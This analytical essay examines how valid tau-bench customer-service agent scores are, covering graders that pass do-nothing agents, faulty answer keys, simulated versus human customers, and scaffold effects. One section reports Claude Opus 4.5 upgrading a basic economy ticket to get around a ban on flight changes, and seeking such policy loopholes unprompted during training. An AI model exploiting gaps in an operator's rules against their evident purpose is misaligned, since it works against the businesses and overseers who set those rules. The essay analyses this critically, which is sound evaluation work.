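The 19 tasks that a program can pass by doing nothing still test whether an agent that is able and eager to act refuses when it should. Such an agent can fail them by making the change the customer asks for, so it doesn't automatically get the 38 points. When Yao and colleagues deleted the airline policy from GPT-4o's prompt, it passed only 10.8% of all the tasks, or between five and six on average. It must therefore have failed at least 13 of those 19.

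However, the grader scores a crash the same as such a refusal. A new version of an agent that crashes more often might therefore lose points on tasks that need a change but gain some on tasks that need a refusal.

The loophole is still open. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tested the graders of 146 airline and banking tasks from tau-bench's successor. For each task, a program turned the answer key into several attempts whose correct grade was known in advance:

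- the key's own actions, which should pass
- the same actions with a harmless addition, such as an extra lookup, which should also pass
- no action at all, which should fail
- near misses, with one step missing or one detail slightly off, which should fail

The graders judged every attempt correctly in 89 tasks. In 33 others, they rejected the empty attempt but accepted at least one near miss, and on average they caught 53% of the near misses in these tasks. In the remaining 24, all from the airline domain, the answer key makes no change to the database. An agent that does nothing gets full marks in 23 of them, which is nearly half of the airline tasks.

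These numbers do not include agents that leave the database in the right state but get there in the wrong way, for example by skipping the required confirmation from the customer.

The successor's grader can check whether the agent made certain tool calls, such as reading the reservation before refusing, but the 24 tasks do not use this check. Using it could make the grading stricter. Developers could also report refusals separately from tasks that need a change, or print the do-nothing score beside the others. Printing that score requires no new tasks and would have shown readers in 2024 that 35.2% was below what a program that does nothing could get.

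### Failing with the right answer

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon (2025) looked for the opposite error. While testing a safeguard that makes an agent ask the customer before each change to the database, they reviewed every retail and airline task by hand and released a corrected set called tau-bench Verified. They list corrections to the answer keys of 24 airline tasks and 18 retail tasks. They also judged the customer's instructions too vague in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. One customer wants to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the key accepts only one.

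In one of the faulty airline tasks, a customer named Daiki Lee wants to change a flight but will not pay more than $100. According to the audit, the change costs more than that, so the agent should instead book a new basic economy ticket from New York to Detroit, charging $51 to a gift card and the remaining $3 to a credit card. The original answer key contains no booking, so it matches the key for a task in which the agent should refuse.

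Assuming that the task requires no text in the agent's messages, these are the grades under the two keys:

| What the agent does | Original key | Corrected key |
|---|---|---|
| Books the new ticket and splits the payment correctly | Fail | Pass |
| Does nothing | Pass | Fail |
| Changes the old flight for more than $100 | Fail | Fail |
| Books the new ticket but puts all $54 on the credit card | Fail | Fail |

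Under the faulty key, an agent that does the task fails and one that does nothing passes. Other keys include a charge for bags that should be free, use the wrong gift card, or list only one of several valid results. Two include certificates for passengers who complain about a delay but keep their flights. Cao thinks the certificate rule can be read two ways, while Cuadron and colleagues think the keys are plainly wrong. Either way, failing these tasks by sending no certificate isn't evidence that an agent can't follow rules.

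Some corrections don't fix a wrong grade. One removes searches and a calculation from the answer key for an airline task, but these steps never change the database, so final-state grading gives the same result with or without them. At least two of the retail corrections are of this kind. The grading therefore failed good agents on fewer tasks than there are corrections.

Some corrections may be mistaken. In one task, a customer claims that the airline has already approved a cancellation by phone. Under the original key, the booking stays unchanged. Under the corrected key, the agent reads the reservation and cancels it, with no step to confirm the phone call. In another task, a customer has two flights on the same day, and the auditors removed the cancellation from the key because the agent should first ask which flight to cancel. Taken literally, the new key would fail an agent that asks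 and then cancels the right flight.

After the corrections, an agent that does nothing can still pass some tasks, and it would probably score about the same as before. The corrections add a change to four airline answer keys that had none, including Daiki Lee's, but they remove all changes from four others.

### One audit behind several corrected versions

*τ²-Bench*, which introduces tau-bench's successor, describes an attempt to improve the older tasks. Reviewers ran a simulation of each task, fixed mistakes by the agent or the customer so that the conversation could continue, and then refined the instructions. Cuadron and colleagues report that the errors in the airline and retail tasks remained after this revision.

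Later versions rely heavily on the Amazon work. Princeton's page for *τ-bench (airline, original)* marks 24 of the 50 tasks as faulty and links to *SABER*, which lists the same number, so the two counts probably reflect one finding. The faults include keys with wrong passenger details, keys with flight cancellations that the policy does not allow agents to make, and requests for dates that have already passed. Princeton dropped all 24 tasks and uses the other 26 for its main results.

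Sierra repaired tasks instead of dropping them, and its code repository lists more than 75 fixes in τ³-bench, based on the analysis by Cuadron and colleagues. In its announcement, Sierra gives most credit to Amazon's audit of the successor benchmark and also thanks outside contributors, including Anthropic. Companies that develop models therefore helped correct a test that ranks models. They are well placed to find faults because they study their models' failures closely, but they have more reason to report an answer key that wrongly fails their model than one that wrongly passes it.

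The telecom tasks seem to have fewer faults. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found no major faults and five minor ones in the 114 tasks, while it found major faults in 77 of the 225 tasks in Aider Polyglot, a programming test. A program assembled the telecom tasks and checked that each repair worked. That kind of check would have exposed many of the errors people made when writing the airline answer keys.

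Alakuijala and colleagues removed 14 of the 300 OfficeBench tasks as infeasible, which is the closest that any study described so far comes to auditing the benchmark's answer key. If they were right, a perfect agent would pass about 95% of the 300 tasks. They looked for impossible tasks, not for lenient checks such as the one that a blank document would pass.

For most of its model-written operating system tasks, AgentBench kept a task only if a reference solution passed the checks. This removes some impossible tasks but does not show that the checks reject wrong solutions. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a newer test of command-line work, and found 28 faulty tasks, about a third of the total. In more than half of these, the grader did not match the instructions. One grader required a database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions did not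 mention.

### Scores and rankings after correction

Cuadron and colleagues ran three models on the original and corrected tasks, three times each. The scores below are for agents without the new safeguard.

| | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
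| Qwen3-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 ranked last on the original airline tasks and first on the corrected ones. The original order meant little, because the best and worst models were only six points, or three tasks, apart. On the corrected tasks, GPT-5 leads Qwen3 by 20 points, a difference the faulty tasks had hidden. In retail, GPT-5 and Claude also changed places, but their scores on the corrected tasks differ by only about one task.

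Some of GPT-5's 34-point gain may come from easier tasks rather than fairer grading, because the auditors also rewrote vague instructions when they corrected the answer keys. The safeguard, which combined asking the customer before each change with reminders of the rules, raised GPT-5's score by 17 points on the original airline tasks but by only three on the corrected ones. This suggests that vagueness mattered, since asking the customer helps most when the request is unclear.

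Princeton's results are consistent with this. The 13 agents on its page for the original tasks average 44%, and the 13 on its page for the cleaned subset, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, average 62%. If these are the same agents, they passed only about 25% of the 24 tasks that Princeton removed. Wrong answer keys could explain such a low figure, but so could harder tasks. Scores on the cleaned subset are also less precise. Near a score of 50%, the margin of error is 19 points with 26 tasks, compared with 14 points with all 50.

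Zhu and colleagues offer a formula for adjusting a score when it is not known which keys are wrong. Let e be the share of wrong keys and p₀ the measured success rate. If every wrong key turns a pass into a fail and a fail into a pass, the true success rate is

p = (1 − e) × p₀ + e × (1 − p₀) = e + (1 − 2e) × p₀

They applied it to BIRD, a test of database queries. An earlier check of 500 BIRD tasks had found that 11.65% of the answer keys were wrong. The leading system's score fell from 74.9% to about 69%. Given the margin of error, its true rank could be anywhere from first to 13th.

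The formula does not suit the airline tasks. If 24 of 50 keys are wrong, it gives every agent a true success rate of about 50%, whatever its score. It wrongly assumes that a wrong key usually turns a fail into a pass. An agent can fail under both the wrong key and the right one, as the last two rows of the Daiki Lee table show. Checking the tasks one by one takes longer but avoids this assumption.

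### Claude Opus 4.5 and the cabin upgrade

An agent can also find a solution that the writer of the answer key did not think of. In November 2025, Anthropic described such a case in its results for Claude Opus 4.5 on tau-bench's successor. A customer wanted to change a basic economy booking, which the rules forbid, so the correct response in the answer key was a refusal. Claude instead upgraded the ticket to a higher cabin, where changes are allowed, and then changed the flights, and the grader marked the task as failed.

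Anthropic's announcement, quoted in the blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025), calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)", while the table of contents of its system card, the technical report on the model, lists it under "Policy loophole discovery". According to passages from the report in Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Claude Opus 4.5*, the model looked for such gaps at several stages of its training without being instructed to. It stopped when Anthropic stated in the policy that the aim was to prevent any route to a change.

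Finding the solution took more skill than simple function calling. The agent had to combine two rules from different parts of the policy and carry out the steps in the right order.

It is harder to decide whether the agent broke a rule. The policy does not explicitly forbid the upgrade, and the customer pays the difference in fare. But an airline sells basic economy cheaply because passengers give up the right to change their flights. If customers could upgrade, change the flight and then downgrade, that restriction would have little effect. An employee who noticed this might ask a supervisor before offering it to everyone.

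The benchmark counts only some of these detours as violations. In the Mia Li example, the correct response is to offer to cancel and rebook, which also gets the customer onto a different flight despite the ban on changes. In one of their corrections, Cuadron and colleagues summarise the policy as "upgrade to economy before changing", which is what Claude did. An agent cannot be expected to work out from the text alone which detours are good service and which are violations.

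Claude therefore followed the rules as written but may have defeated their purpose. Clearer wording stopped the behaviour, which supports this reading, since a model that was ignoring the airline's rules would probably have ignored the clearer version too. Anthropic has an interest in presenting a failed task as a sign of intelligence, but the policy's wording is public and supports its case.

A grader should fail this solution only if the policy forbids it. Otherwise, the developers should accept both final databases, or state the missing rule and rerun the task. Sierra rewrote the customer scripts in τ³-bench, which settles how the solutions are graded, but the policy still doesn't state what the airline intends.

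A pass would also hide the fact that the agent looks for gaps in a company's rules, which the company would want to know because the next gap might cost it money. Counting such cases separately would show this, whereas a grade of 0 mixes them with ordinary mistakes such as cancelling the wrong booking.

### The case for comparing databases

Yao and colleagues chose to compare final databases because the method is fast and needs no human judgement. An audit of the main alternative, in which a language model reads the agent's work and decides whether it is right, supports them. Zhang and colleagues tested the model that judges all 500 tasks of MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for the use of tools:

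| Test of the judge | Tasks with the wrong result |
|---|---|
| Grade the same answer twice | 72 got two different grades |
| Grade a correct answer in other words | 47 failed |
| Grade numbers 4% off, within the permitted 5% | 100 failed |
| Grade numbers 6% off, outside the permitted 5% | 40 passed |

Database comparison always gives the same attempt the same grade. In the 146 airline and banking tasks, it also never rejected an attempt because of a harmless extra step. Its errors come mostly from the answer keys, which auditors can read, dispute and correct once for everybody. A judge's errors are harder to remove because they can change from one run to the next.

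But the comparison is objective only about whether two databases match, and someone still had to decide what the correct database was. Zhang and colleagues built their test attempts from the answer keys and assumed that the keys were right, so a grader with a mistaken key could pass their audit perfectly. Daiki Lee's original key would have failed the audit only because an agent that does nothing passes.

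The comparison also covers only what the database records. It does not check whether the agent asked before acting, explained a refusal or gave a true reason for it. A language model judge could check these points, while the database comparison still decided whether the agent made the right changes. The judge's mistakes would then affect only the points that the database comparison cannot check, and people could review a sample of its verdicts.

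## Simulated customers and real ones

Even with a correct answer key, a tau-bench task works only if the customer asks for what the script describes. Premise 5 is that the simulated user behaves like a person. The score can be taken at face value only if the agent would succeed about as often with real customers as with a language model playing them.

Researchers have asked whether the simulated customer follows its script, whether it behaves like people, and whether agents get the same scores with it as with real customers. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the others. A simulated customer that politely recites every order number follows its script but is unlike most shoppers, and one with an odd writing style may still lead the agent to the same successes and failures as a real customer would. The voice tests raise the same questions because a language model writes the caller's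 lines there too.

### Keeping to the script

For *τ²-Bench*, pairs of annotators read 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent. They looked for messages in which the customer broke the general guidelines, contradicted the script, misused a tool or continued the conversation unnaturally. They called an error critical if it made the task impossible and benign if the agent could still succeed.

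| | Conversations | Critical errors | Benign errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13 (13%) | 34 (34%) | 47% |
| Retail | 50 | 6 (12%) | 14 (28%) | 40% |
| Telecom | 50 | 3 (6%) | 5 (10%) | 16% |

One caption in the paper lists no critical errors for telecom, but the paper's own counts include three. Barres and colleagues attribute telecom's lower error rate to the customer's mock phone, which limits what the customer can do and report. The difference in total errors between telecom and retail is too large to be due to chance, but the difference in critical errors, three in telecom and six in retail, could be.

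At these rates, even a perfect agent would pass only about 88% of retail episodes. If critical errors occurred at random, it would pass the same task four times in a row only about 60% of the time (0.88 to the fourth power).

Newer models do not necessarily solve the problem. For *J-tau*, the Japanese version of the benchmark, Yano, Hirako and colleagues tried three open models as customers, pairing each with three agents. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the conversations.

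| Simulated customer | Conversations with any error | With a critical error |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54–63% | 18–24% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 66–78% | 34–50% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70–84% | 42–52% |

Artificial Analysis uses Qwen3-235B as the customer in its own runs of tau-bench's successor. These critical-error rates are not comparable with those from 2025, because the language, the judge and the definition of a critical error differ. The judge may also be too strict. With GLM-5.2 as both agent and customer, the agent passed about 90% of J-tau episodes, so many conversations with a "critical" error apparently still ended in a pass.

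The simulated customer's mistakes affected the retail scores. GPT-5.6 Sol attributed 36 of the GLM-5.2 agent's 63 failed retail episodes to the customer. Most customer-caused failures happened because the customer ended the conversation too early. When Yano and colleagues gave the customer its general guidelines in English instead of Japanese and left the agent unchanged, customer-caused failures fell from 36 to 12 and the agent's success rate rose from 82% to 89%.

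Simulated customers can also make errors that don't change the agent's score. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) grades simulated customers on how well they follow their instructions in tau-bench tasks, and reports that their most common failure barely shows up in the agent's reward. A developer who tracks only the success rate would miss it.

### Scores with people in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent was always GPT-4o, tested on the 115 retail tasks. Its success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This nine-point range is more than twice the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo as retail agents in 2024. Sonnet 4.5 may write more clearly than the others, or its training data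 may have included the tasks. Either way, scores from runs with different simulated customers are not directly comparable.

To compare simulated customers with people, the researchers first ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They sorted the tasks by number of successes (zero to five) and picked three from each of the six levels, so the simulated success rate on these 18 tasks is exactly 50%. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each played the customer in four of the tasks, using scripts without names or personality descriptions. Most groups had about 40 people.

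The American participants spoke either Standard American English or African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. The last column below shows how far apart the success rates with people and with simulated customers were, on average, at each level of difficulty.

| Customers | Agent's success rate | Average gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | |
| United States, all | 45.2% | 15.1 |
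| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| AAVE | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The overall success rate for Standard American English speakers was almost the same as with simulated customers, but for AAVE speakers it was nearly 11 points lower. After the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, Standard American English speakers still had odds of success about 1.8 times those of AAVE speakers. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rate was 52.1% for Standard American English speakers and 33.4% for AAVE speakers, though the older AAVE group had only 22 people. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

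The study does not show why the agent served AAVE speakers worse. The agent called the right tool with wrong details at least once in 39% of their conversations, compared with 25% for Standard American English speakers, which could mean that it misunderstood the AAVE speakers. But all the AAVE speakers were Black, all the Standard American English speakers were White, and participants reported their own dialect, so the groups may have differed in ways other than how they wrote. A shop that tested its agent only with GPT-4o as the customer would not have found the difference in service.

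### What a rerun would change

Seshadri and colleagues also conclude that simulated customers make the hardest tasks look too hard and moderate tasks look too easy. The agent failed the three hardest tasks on all five simulated attempts but succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with American participants. On the three tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

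However, the hardest tasks were in that group because the agent had failed them five times, and some of those failures were probably bad luck. A rerun with the same simulated customer would therefore recover part of the difference. If the chances of success on different tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a task with c successes in five attempts has an expected chance of

(c + 1) / (5 + 2)

on the next attempt. For a task with no successes, this is 1/7, or 14%. So nearly half of the rise from zero to 30.8% could have happened without any people.

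This effect cannot explain the drop on the moderate tasks, whose expected rate on a rerun is 57%. But the 60% rate comes from only nine successes in 15 runs, so its margin of error is about 25 points, and the drop to 39.0% is within that margin.

The researchers later reran the 18 tasks with an instruction telling the simulated customer to be less polite. Eleven tasks changed difficulty level, which the researchers take as evidence that difficulty depends on the customer's instructions. But under the same assumption of evenly spread chances, about 11 of the 18 would change level on a rerun without the new instruction.

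Luck also inflates the average gaps in the table. With five simulated runs per task and three tasks per level, luck would produce a gap of roughly 11 points on average even if people and simulated customers were interchangeable. The 11.7-point gap for Standard American English speakers is therefore little evidence of a difference, but the 20.3-point gap for AAVE speakers is well above the level expected from luck. Running each task 20 or 30 more times with the simulated customer would give a much better comparison without more participants.

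### Politeness, short answers and the User-Sim Index

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, covers all 165 retail and airline tasks. The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers, three for each task, and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The agent was GPT-5.2.

People wrote less and were less polite than the simulated customers. The table compares their messages with those of GPT-4o:

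| Share of the customer's messages | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Suggest a different approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

In one retail task, a customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the human participant typed only the name and postcode. The lookup failed, the agent asked again, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same facts in full sentences, later confirmed the order and refund method in one message, and finished in three turns. In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong reservation. The person repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and asked for help finding the right one.

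The researchers combine such measurements into the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100:

index = (style + information + clarification + reactions + ratings + 100 × (1 − gap)) / 6

The first four parts compare how simulated and real customers write, how much they reveal at once, how they ask for clarification and how they react to problems. "Ratings" measures how closely a model's ratings of the agent match people's. The gap is the average difference in success rates across levels of difficulty, as in the previous study.

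The score for each behaviour is twice the smaller of the two rates, divided by their sum and multiplied by 100. GPT-4o used polite expressions in 49.0% of messages and people used them in 15.3%, so the score for polite expressions is 2 × 15.3 / 64.3 × 100, or about 48.

When groups of people are compared with one another, they score 92.7. The highest-scoring model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0, and GPT-4o scores 71.2. Stronger models do not reliably make more lifelike customers. Claude Opus 4 scores 59.2, well below the much weaker GPT-4o-mini at 72.1.

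Some parts of the index matter more for agents than others. A customer who withholds an order number makes the agent's task harder, but one who uses fewer dashes probably doesn't, even though dashes count towards the style score. The measurements rely on matching words and patterns. The reaction measure counts frustrated or accusing words anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

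### The "easy mode"

GPT-5.2 passed 63.6% of the tasks when people played the customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as customers, passing 77.8% with the most favourable one. The Carnegie Mellon researchers call this an "easy mode", in which cooperative customers don't send the vague and impatient messages that make customer service difficult.

That explanation is plausible, but in the paper's data more lifelike behaviour does not reliably bring more accurate scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an index of 60.3, yet its gap in success rates is 8.1 points, the same as the gap between groups of people. GPT-5.1 has a much better index, 73.5, but a gap of 17.2 points. A developer who wants realistic scores should therefore look at the gap rather than the combined index.

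Telling a model to act more like a person can also make it less realistic in some ways. In a test on 50 tasks, the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

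Another approach is to train a model on the user's side of real conversations. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, reports that AI assistants appear to perform substantially worse with such models. But lower scores don't prove that the simulated users are realistic. In the Carnegie Mellon study, agents scored lower with UserLM-8B, a model of this kind, than with people, but UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. The researchers attribute the low agent scores to UserLM-8B's trouble following complicated scripts.

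### Customers' opinions and the grader's

After each conversation in the Carnegie Mellon study, participants said whether the agent had completed their task. Their answers were only weakly associated with tau-bench's reward (0.168 on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). They considered 70.6% of the episodes with a reward of 0 successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 unsuccessful or only partly successful. They also rated passed and failed episodes nearly the same for efficiency, smoothness and overall quality.

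Part of the disagreement comes from correct refusals. A customer who is refused a refund may not call the conversation a success, even if the agent followed company policy correctly. The survey had a separate answer for tasks the agent could not complete because of company policy, and 81% of the episodes with this answer had a reward of 1.

Customers also cannot see the database, so someone who hears that a refund is on its way will probably report success even if the agent sent the money to the wrong card. In other cases the customer may be right and the grader wrong, because tau-bench's original answer keys contain many errors. The weak association therefore does not show that customers' opinions would be a better test of competence, though it does show that a company should not use a tau-bench score to predict customer satisfaction.

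Asking the simulated customer to rate the agent would not solve this. On a three-point scale, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, although it was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete.

### Where the two human studies agree

| | Seshadri and colleagues | Carnegie Mellon researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Tasks | 18 retail | 115 retail, 50 airline |
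| Success rate with people | 45.2% (United States) | 63.6% |
| Success rate with simulated customers | 50.0% (GPT-4o) | Up to 77.8% |
| Polite messages, people | 19.9% | 15.3% |
| Polite messages, GPT-4o | 39.2% | 49.0% |

Both studies found that simulated customers use polite expressions roughly two to three times as often as people, and that an agent's score depends on which model simulates the customer. Agents in both studies usually did somewhat worse with people. The Carnegie Mellon researchers describe a broad advantage for agents with simulated customers, but Seshadri and colleagues found almost no overall difference for speakers of Standard American English. The Carnegie Mellon study did not compare dialects, so it did not test the finding about AAVE speakers.

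The studies also handled participants' mistakes differently. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of the simulated ones. The Carnegie Mellon researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had followed the instructions and answered the survey carefully. This should have removed many of the customer's mistakes, yet the agent still did worse with people than with most of the models that played customers, so careless participants are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

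### Paid participants are not real customers either

A defender of simulated customers could reply that the people in these studies were also imitating customers. They were paid to pretend they had bought an air purifier, and they could misread the script or forget parts of it, whereas a person with a broken air purifier knows what is wrong with it. Some failures with these participants may therefore result from mistakes that a real customer would not make.

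Real customers can also decide that a goal is no longer worth the trouble and give up, which could turn a pass into a failure. Neither kind of stand-in does this. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), which compares simulated shoppers with real purchase decisions, points out that tau-bench's customer ends the conversation only when it has reached its goal. The human participants had fixed goals too, so comparing them with language models cannot show how often a real customer would give up after the agent's fifth question.

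As the reply says, neither study measures how often an agent would succeed in a real shop. But both studies tested the premise directly by changing who played the customer while keeping the request, the agent and the grader the same. If the score changes when a paid participant replaces a language model, there is little reason to expect it to stay the same with real customers.

### Testing the tests of simulated customers

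*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) avoids role-play by starting from 351 real sessions in which 348 people worked with agents on things they wanted for themselves, such as web apps, games and design files. A language model then replayed each person's part with a new agent.

The researchers deliberately introduced ten faults into the simulated users, including pursuing a different goal, stopping too early, favouring a particular agent and approving broken work. Three earlier sets of measures detected only five or six of the ten. Their combined scores were even better for users who approved broken work than for normal users.

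The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index also did poorly. The index is meant to measure, among other behaviours, whether simulated users reveal too much too early. But when one group of simulated users revealed all their requirements at the start, the behavioural part scored a normal group higher only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The new measures detected all ten faults, but this is less impressive because the same researchers designed both the faults and the measures. Detecting a fault on average is also easier than identifying individual faulty conversations. With a threshold that let through 5% of the faulty conversations, the best new measure let through only 10% of the normal ones.

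Zhou and colleagues then compared six simulated users, including the one from tau-bench's successor, on three scores out of 100:

| Simulated user | Ranks agents as real users do | Behaves like real users as a group | Stays true to the individual user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile of the user, played by Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| SimulatorArena, GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 |

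The most lifelike simulated user was again not the most useful for judging agents. SimulatorArena's user put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as real users did, compared with 26 for the user played by Claude Sonnet 5. τ²-bench's user scored low at ranking agents, but this is only indirect evidence about customer service, because its developers did not design it to review web apps and games. The real users' ranking, used as the reference, also depends on one language model's interpretation of their reactions.

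For a shop manager choosing between two agents, the ranking matters more than the exact scores. If simulated customers raised every agent's score by ten points, the better agent would still come first. But in each of the two human studies, people talked to only one agent, so neither study shows whether the ranking would change with real customers. The Carnegie Mellon researchers recommend comparing many agents with simulated customers first, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain to check that the ranking holds.

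## Whether a score carries over to other tools, prompts and settings

A company that picks an agent by its benchmark score will usually run it with different tools, instructions and customers. Premise 6 is that the agent's ability survives this change. It may fail for four reasons:

- The score may owe a lot to the scaffold, which the company will replace with its own.
- The agent may have seen the test tasks or their answers.
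- The model may have trained in the benchmark's environment and learned its commands rather than the work.
- Real shops and offices may pose problems that the simulation leaves out.

### One model in several scaffolds

The tau-bench paper compared two ways of letting a model act. With native function calling, the model returns a structured call in a format its developer trained it to produce. With a text format, the model writes its next action as ordinary text, and the scaffold extracts it. One text format, called ReAct, also has the model write its reasoning before each action. With the strongest models of 2024, function calling worked best.

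Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, tested three models on tau-bench's retail tasks, using each of the four scaffolds in the benchmark's own code. Changing the scaffold moved a single model's success rate by up to 26.7 points and changed how the models ranked. But they ran each model with each scaffold only once, on 15 tasks, so 26.7 points is a difference of four tasks, which is too few to rule out luck. All three models did worst with ReAct, which is slightly better evidence that the scaffold matters. If the scaffolds were equally good, the same one would come last for all three models about one time in 16.

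The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project at Princeton University, provides larger samples. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, including tau-bench's airline domain, in 21,730 episodes that cost about $40,000. HAL's results page, *TAU-bench Airline*, lists 11 models or reasoning settings twice, once for each of two scaffolds. One scaffold is a tool-calling agent, and the other is probably the general-purpose scaffold that HAL uses on several benchmarks. The page names the scaffold for only some entries. In those entries, tool calling cost about half as much as the alternative, so the table sorts the scores by cost.

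| Model | Cheaper run (probably tool calling) | More expensive run |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 56% | 18% |
| o3 | 54% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 48% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 44% | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 54% |

If cost identifies the scaffold, o4-mini beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 12 points with one scaffold and lost by 38 with the other. Each score comes from a single run of 50 tasks, so the 12-point gap could be luck, but the 38-point gap is much too large to be luck. A program that does nothing passes 38% of these tasks, so an agent that scored 18% must have made many wrong changes, unless HAL counted crashed episodes as failures.

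HAL also found that the better scaffold depended on the model on Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing. Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Specialised scaffolds usually beat the general-purpose one, winning 9 of 12 comparisons on a test of reproducing research results and 11 of 12 on software repairs. *A²E* (2026) compared nine scaffolds, all with GPT-5.6-SOL. Anthropic's scaffold came first on tau-bench even though the model was OpenAI's, and CrewAI came first on a search benchmark.

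On coding tests, a current model's score can change with the scaffold it runs in. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own. The difference was smaller on another set of software repairs, for which *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares Anthropic's published score of 80.9% for the same model with 77.6% in OpenHands, an open scaffold.

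In office work, the choice of scaffold may matter less. *BankerToolBench* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on investment banking tasks in three open scaffolds. The scaffold had a modest effect on the quality of the work but a large effect on how long it took. All three were mature, general-purpose systems, which probably differ less from each other than function calling does from a text format.

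### Reasoning settings and reworded requests

More reasoning doesn't reliably raise an agent's score. Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher reasoning setting gave the same or lower accuracy in 21 of their 36 comparisons. The effect can also depend on the scaffold. On the airline tasks, o4-mini's score rose from 36% to 56% with more reasoning in what was apparently the tool-calling scaffold, but fell from 22% to 18% in the other.

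Rewording the request has a smaller effect on tau-bench. According to Princeton's page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 13 agents kept between 77% and 100% of their ordinary accuracy on paraphrased requests. The median was 89%, which would lower a 56% pass rate to about 50%.

Rabanser and colleagues found much larger drops for several models on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions. They suggest that tau-bench's tools leave few valid ways to complete a task, so a reworded request still leads to one of them. An agent that handles paraphrases well on tau-bench may therefore handle them less well in a job where tasks can be completed in more ways.

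### Ranking models and ranking whole agents

A new scaffold changes the ranking of models only if it affects some models' scores more than others'. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured how often this is a problem in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, using 30,859 episodes from 22 benchmarks, including HAL's airline results.

They split the variation in results into parts. In simplified notation, V(model) is the variance from lasting differences between models. V(model, task) comes from models suiting some tasks better than others, and V(model, scaffold) from their suiting some scaffolds better than others. V(rest) is everything else. With n tasks and s scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

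reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model, task)/n + V(model, scaffold)/s + V(rest)/(n × s)]

A reliability of 1 would mean that scores differ only because of lasting differences between models. Adding tasks shrinks the terms with n but doesn't change V(model, scaffold)/s. Suppose V(model) and V(model, scaffold) are equal. Then, however many tasks the benchmark has, the reliability can't exceed 1/2 with one scaffold or 4/5 with four.

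The reliability of the ranking was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but for models alone it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, depending on the benchmark. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability for models alone by no more than about 0.10.

A company that buys a finished agent can therefore trust a ranking of finished agents, at least for tasks like those in the benchmark. One that buys access to a model and builds its own scaffold has much weaker evidence, and would do better to look for a model that scores well in several scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues point out that neither kind of reliability shows that the tasks represent real use.

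### Why two published scores may not be comparable

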